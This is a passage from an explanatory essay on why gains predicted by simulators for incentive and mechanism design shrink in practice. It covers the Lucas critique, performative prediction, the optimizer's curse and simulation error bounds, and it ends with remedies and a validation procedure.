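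Live markets for agents are already opening. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes one where agents make small automated payments and build lasting reputations. Reputation was the least effective of CoopEval's four approaches, although simple ratings might work better than showing agents raw histories. Some markets may not yet have an allocation rule to tune. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) identifies allocation, which determines who gets scarce goods, as the missing layer in protocols for commerce between agents.

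## Why simulated gains shrink and how to check for it

Gains predicted in simulation can shrink in the real world because participants may behave differently once the rules change, and because a search for the best rule tends to pick one whose simulated gain is too high. Economists and statisticians studied both problems long before anyone used reinforcement learning to train incentive designers.

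### Behaviour that depends on the rules

Robert Lucas aimed his 1976 critique at the models that governments used to compare policies. They had the general form

*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, εₜ)

where *y*ₜ is the state of the economy at time *t*, *x*ₜ is the policy, εₜ is chance, and θ is a set of fixed numbers describing behaviour, such as the share of extra income that people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, changed *x* and calculated the result. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objects that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the policy to be. A new policy therefore changes θ as well as *x*.

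One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machinery. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and the firm's capital costs 14% a year. Using the machine for a year costs the firm $29, which is $114 for the price and the capital minus the $85 the machine is still worth. A permanent 10% credit lowers the value of new and used machines alike, so the cost falls to $26.10.

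Now suppose the credit lasts one year and then disappears for five years on average. In a credit year, the firm pays $90 for a machine worth $85 at the end of the year, so the cost is only $17.60. In other years the cost is $30.70, because the machine will lose extra value if the credit returns. The credit therefore lowers the cost by $13.10 instead of $2.90, and in Lucas's model investment responds about 4.5 times as strongly. The standard forecasts treated every tax change as permanent, so they missed this larger response.

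Lucas also argues that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies. Forecasters kept their models accurate by correcting for recent errors, and those corrections do not show what would happen under a different policy.

The Lucas critique gives a reason to expect behaviour to change when the rules do, but it doesn't predict the size of the change. In Boston, for example, refitting the school-choice models after the reform did not significantly improve them. Lucas thought responses would be easiest to forecast when a government announces a clear rule that people understand. Designers should therefore explain a rule in trials as fully as they would after adopting it.

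### Predictions that change their own data

Machine-learning researchers study a related problem called performative prediction, in which acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write *D*(θ) for the data that appear once someone makes decisions with a model whose parameters are θ. The best model minimises

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ)

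where *Z* is a person's characteristics and outcome, and ℓ is the model's loss on that person. Ordinary training treats the data as fixed, but here a change in θ alters both the predictions and the data. In incentive design, the mechanism *m* corresponds to θ, and the participants' response *B*(*m*) corresponds to *D*(θ).

Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose 20% of borrowers default at an interest rate of 25%, and only 5% would default at 5.3%. If defaulters repay nothing, the bank breaks even at either rate. A bank that expects 20% to default charges 25%, sees 20% default and concludes that its prediction was right. Even if it refits its model every month, it will keep charging 25%, although borrowers would be much better off at the lower rate.

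A model like the bank's is performatively stable, meaning that no other model would do better on the data that results from its use. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting leads to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and small changes to the model change behaviour only slightly. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to the best one. Otherwise, refitting may never settle on a model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which it settles on the one with the highest loss.

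An accurate forecast under the current rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence outcomes, yet whose predictions no practical test can distinguish from those outcomes. The paper also raises the question of whether such predictors are valuable. The bank's model would pass an accuracy test, but only a trial at a lower rate could show what borrowers are losing.

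### How a search selects errors

A forecast can also be too high when behaviour has not changed. Suppose 100 bonus schemes are equally good, and the simulator's forecast for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The forecasts are right on average, but the designer picks the highest one. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 12.5 points, so the chosen scheme looks about that much better than it is.

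| Equally good schemes compared | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 10 | 7.7 points |
| 100 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 16.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | about 24 points |

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The table assumes independent errors, but similar schemes often share errors, which makes the overestimate smaller. A scheme that is clearly the best can also win without a lucky error, and Smith and Winkler (2007) report in their correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* that the expected disappointment falls as the true values of the options move further apart.

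According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper, both papers used Bayesian analysis to deal with the problem. In its simplest form, this moves each forecast towards the average:

adjusted forecast = μ + (*f* − μ) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here *f* is the raw forecast, μ is the average true gain across the schemes, τ is the standard deviation of the true gains, and σ is the standard deviation of the simulator's errors. If μ is 0 and both τ and σ are 5, a forecast gain of 20 points becomes 10. If the schemes are all equally good, τ is 0 and every forecast becomes μ. The designer can learn σ only by comparing earlier forecasts with real results.

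Simulator errors can mislead a designer trained by reinforcement learning more than one that picks the highest-scoring scheme from a list, because training keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever the simulator overrates. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, 2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial step that a policy learns to repeat.

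The guarantee on forecast error depends on a coverage constant, κ, which is an upper bound on how many times more often a situation can occur under a policy than in the records. If a situation makes up 1% of the records but 40% of the situations under a new rule, κ is at least 40. The limit on the forecast error is then at least 40 times as high as it would be if the new rule produced the same mix of situations as the records. If a situation occurs under the new rule but never in the records, there is no guarantee.

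### How errors grow over time

Small errors can also build up when a simulator runs for many steps. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how far the forecast for a fixed policy can be from the truth. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give this version for a process with *H* steps:

|*V* − *V̂*| ≤ ε_R × *H* + ε_T × *H*(*H* − 1)/4

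- *V* is the expected total reward in the real world, and *V̂* is the expected total in the simulator. The reward in each step is between 0 and 1, so neither total can exceed *H*.
- ε_R is the largest possible error in the expected reward for one step.
- ε_T is the largest possible error in predicting the next state. To measure it, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. If two outcomes have probabilities of 70% and 30% and the simulator predicts 71% and 29%, the error is 0.02.

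Reward errors add up at each step, so their total grows in proportion to *H*. A wrong next state can affect every later step, so the part of the limit that comes from these errors grows roughly with the square of *H*. Lobel and Parr show that the usual formula overstates the possible error in long runs, because it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They derive the lowest limit that is always valid. The table compares the two limits when ε_R is 0 and ε_T is 0.02.

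| Steps | Usual limit, as a share of the maximum reward | Lowest valid limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| 40 | 19.5% | 17.2% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 36.6% |
| 1,000 | over 100% | 90.0% |

The rows for 40 and 1,000 steps match the common-pool game and the AI Economist. These limits are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel. But ε_R and ε_T must cover every situation and every policy, including those absent from the data, so a designer can't calculate them from her records.

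The lemma bounds the forecast error for one fixed policy. A designer who uses the simulator to choose between policies can lose up to twice that bound. Suppose the best policy is worth 100 but has a forecast of 90, while another is worth 80 but has a forecast of 91. Neither forecast is off by more than 11, but the designer loses 20 by choosing the policy with the higher forecast.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that some methods run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time because errors build up so quickly. Short runs can miss slow responses, such as Uber drivers' adjustment to new fares, which took eight weeks. A simulator that predicts a week at a time could cover that period in eight steps, though each step would probably be harder to predict.

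### Imitating behaviour or inferring goals

Virtual players imitate what people did. The alternative is to infer what people want from their choices and calculate how they would pursue it under a new rule, as Pathak and Shi did for Boston's families. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that this approach can also predict poorly outside its training data.

A simulator that imitates past behaviour can miss a jump from one equilibrium to another. Suppose 100 colleagues can join a lift-sharing scheme. Joining costs each person $5 a day in inconvenience and gives them a benefit worth 10 cents a day for every other member, since more members mean shorter waits. Nobody wants to be first, and trial subsidies of $1, $2 and $4 a day don't change that, so a simulator that imitates behaviour in those trials predicts no members at $6. But everyone joins at $6, and they stay when the subsidy ends because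 the benefit to each of them is now $9.90 a day, more than the $5 inconvenience.

A model of the colleagues' goals could have predicted this jump, but the standard theory of performative prediction could not, because it assumes that behaviour changes smoothly as the deployed model changes. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this assumption as the main difference between that theory and approaches that model what people want.

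More data of the same kind may not help. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a navigation app that learns to direct drivers by imitating an older version. It proves that an imitation can match the original perfectly in every situation that normally occurs and still give someone a strong reason to ignore its advice, because the records do not show what the original would have recommended after a driver left the suggested route. The proof concerns the imitation of a coordinator, but a simulator of participants can have the same gap. If everyone in the records followed a rule, the records do not show how the others would react to someone who broke it. The paper's solutions require either data that cover such situations or an expert who can say what to do in them.

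Inferring goals is difficult because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a translator earns $40 an hour and always works 30 hours a week. She may stop because she has reached a target of $1,200, or because her children come home from school. If her pay rises to $50 an hour, she will work 24 hours in the first case and 30 in the second. Data from a single pay rate can't distinguish these explanations, so a designer learns more from trying several mechanisms than from collecting more records under one.

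Some goals remain hidden in data on people's behavior. Tacchetti and colleagues note that people rarely use strategies that would leave them worse off in the current equilibrium, so the data contain little evidence about when people would use those strategies. For example, if a tax office's audits keep everyone honest, its records contain little evidence about when people would cheat.

### Participants who game the rule or the data

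Participants may also look for ways to exploit a rule. Tacchetti and colleagues think it may well be possible to train a participant that seriously disrupts a learned mechanism, much as small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. A designer could test for this before release by freezing the rule and training an agent to exploit it. But the test finds only exploits that the simulator allows. The AI Economist's agents, for instance, could not learn to hide income.

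Others may try to influence the data used to train the next rule. Suppose an advertiser bids low for 30 days and gives up $20 of profit a day, or $600 in total. The platform's model might then set a lower reserve price that saves the advertiser $5 a day for a year, or $1,825 in total. Baidu had so few major advertisers per keyword that a single one could have had a large effect on the model. Someone who plays an experimental game once, among thousands of other players, has little to gain from influencing the data.

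### Remedies and their costs

The designer can penalise rules that are far from the data, an approach that researchers call pessimism. She might score each rule as

forecast gain − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a familiar rule has a forecast gain of 6 points and an uncertainty of 1, while an unusual rule has a forecast gain of 10 and an uncertainty of 6. With λ at 1, the familiar rule wins by 5 to 4. With λ at 0.5, the unusual rule wins by 7 to 5.5. Pessimism protects the designer from many of the simulator's errors, but it can also lead her to reject a much better rule because nobody has tried anything like it. This cost is highest when all the existing rules are bad.

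Another approach is to train several simulators and look for a rule that does well in all of them. Dann and colleagues describe this as a popular way to measure uncertainty, since the data are probably thin where the simulators disagree. It takes more computation, and agreement can be misleading. For example, ten straight-line models of the driver bonus would all have missed the limit on drivers' hours. Simulators with different assumptions, such as one that imitates behaviour and one that infers goals, are more useful.

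Restricting the designer to simple rules gives it fewer opportunities to exploit the simulator. In the table of equally good schemes, comparing 10 schemes instead of 1,000 reduces the overestimate from 16.2 points to 7.7. Simple rules are also easier to explain, which by Lucas's argument should make people's responses easier to forecast. However, the best simple rule may earn less than the best complex one. In the common-pool game, for example, the one-line rule earned less than the retrained designer.

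Refitting the simulator after each trial, as HCMD-zero did, provides data on the rules the designer is considering. But each round takes time and new participants, and the process can get stuck, as the bank did. To avoid this, the designer should sometimes test a rule that the current simulator does not favour. Dann and colleagues propose a more systematic version, in which an algorithm looks for policies that expose the simulator's largest errors and collects new data under those policies. In control tasks, this reduced errors in the regions that mattered most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. With people, it would mean deliberately imposing rules whose effects are hard to predict, which might be unethical for taxes or medical care.

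A staged release starts with a small group and expands only if the results are good. This limits the harm from a bad rule but delays the benefits of a good one. A small trial can miss effects that appear only when everyone takes part. If only 20 of the 100 colleagues could join the lift-sharing scheme, membership would be worth at most $1.90 a day, and all 20 would leave when the subsidy ended. A trial can also mislead if people know it is temporary, for the same reason as Lucas's tax credit. Workers who expect a bonus to end in a month may move work into that month, so the trial would overstate the effect of a permanent bonus.

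### A validation procedure

A designer can test much of this before a full release, and she should begin by leaving whole mechanisms out of the training data. If a shop has tried discounts of 0%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, she can fit the simulator to the first four and test its prediction for 20%. Leaving out a random fifth of the customers instead would be an easier test, because the simulator would only have to predict new people under familiar discounts. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar distinction in tests of Centaur, a language model tuned on psychology experiments. Its developers checked its predictions for both new participants and new experiments. The mechanisms left out should include the most extreme ones, since an optimiser is likely to move towards them. Dann and colleagues also recommend reporting the largest error across the policies left out of training.

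Before the live trial, the designer should freeze the simulator and record its forecasts, as Pathak and Shi did in Boston. She should also record what range of results she would count as a success. Recording forecasts for a few randomly chosen rules, and testing those rules alongside the winner, also helps. If the forecasts for the random rules are right on average but the winner's is 12 points too high, the search probably chose the winner because of an error in its forecast. If all the forecasts are about 12 points too high, the simulator is biased.

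The forecasts then need a crude baseline for comparison. Suppose two discounts raise sales by 4% and 10%, and the simulator predicted 6% and 9%. Its average error is 1.5 points. If the last discount raised sales by 5%, a manager who expected the same from both would have been off by 3 points on average, twice the simulator's error. The 2017 forecast of total lung transplants, by contrast, hardly beat its crude baseline.

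An upper benchmark is useful too, because people don't always give the same answers twice. Hullman and colleagues describe interview-based simulations of 1,000 people that predicted their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced them two weeks later. Measuring the simulations against perfect accuracy would have understated how well they did.

Finally, the designer should check subgroups as well as averages. If a new rule raises one half of the population's income by 5% and lowers the other half's by 5%, a forecast of no average change is correct but misses both changes. The lung forecast for 2023 was roughly right about total deaths but wrong about type O patients. The designer should choose the subgroups in advance, starting with those that the new rule treats differently. If she checks 20 groups at the usual 5% threshold, she should expect about one false alarm even when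 every forecast is right. Small groups also need larger or longer trials, because a small or short one may not reveal even serious harm.
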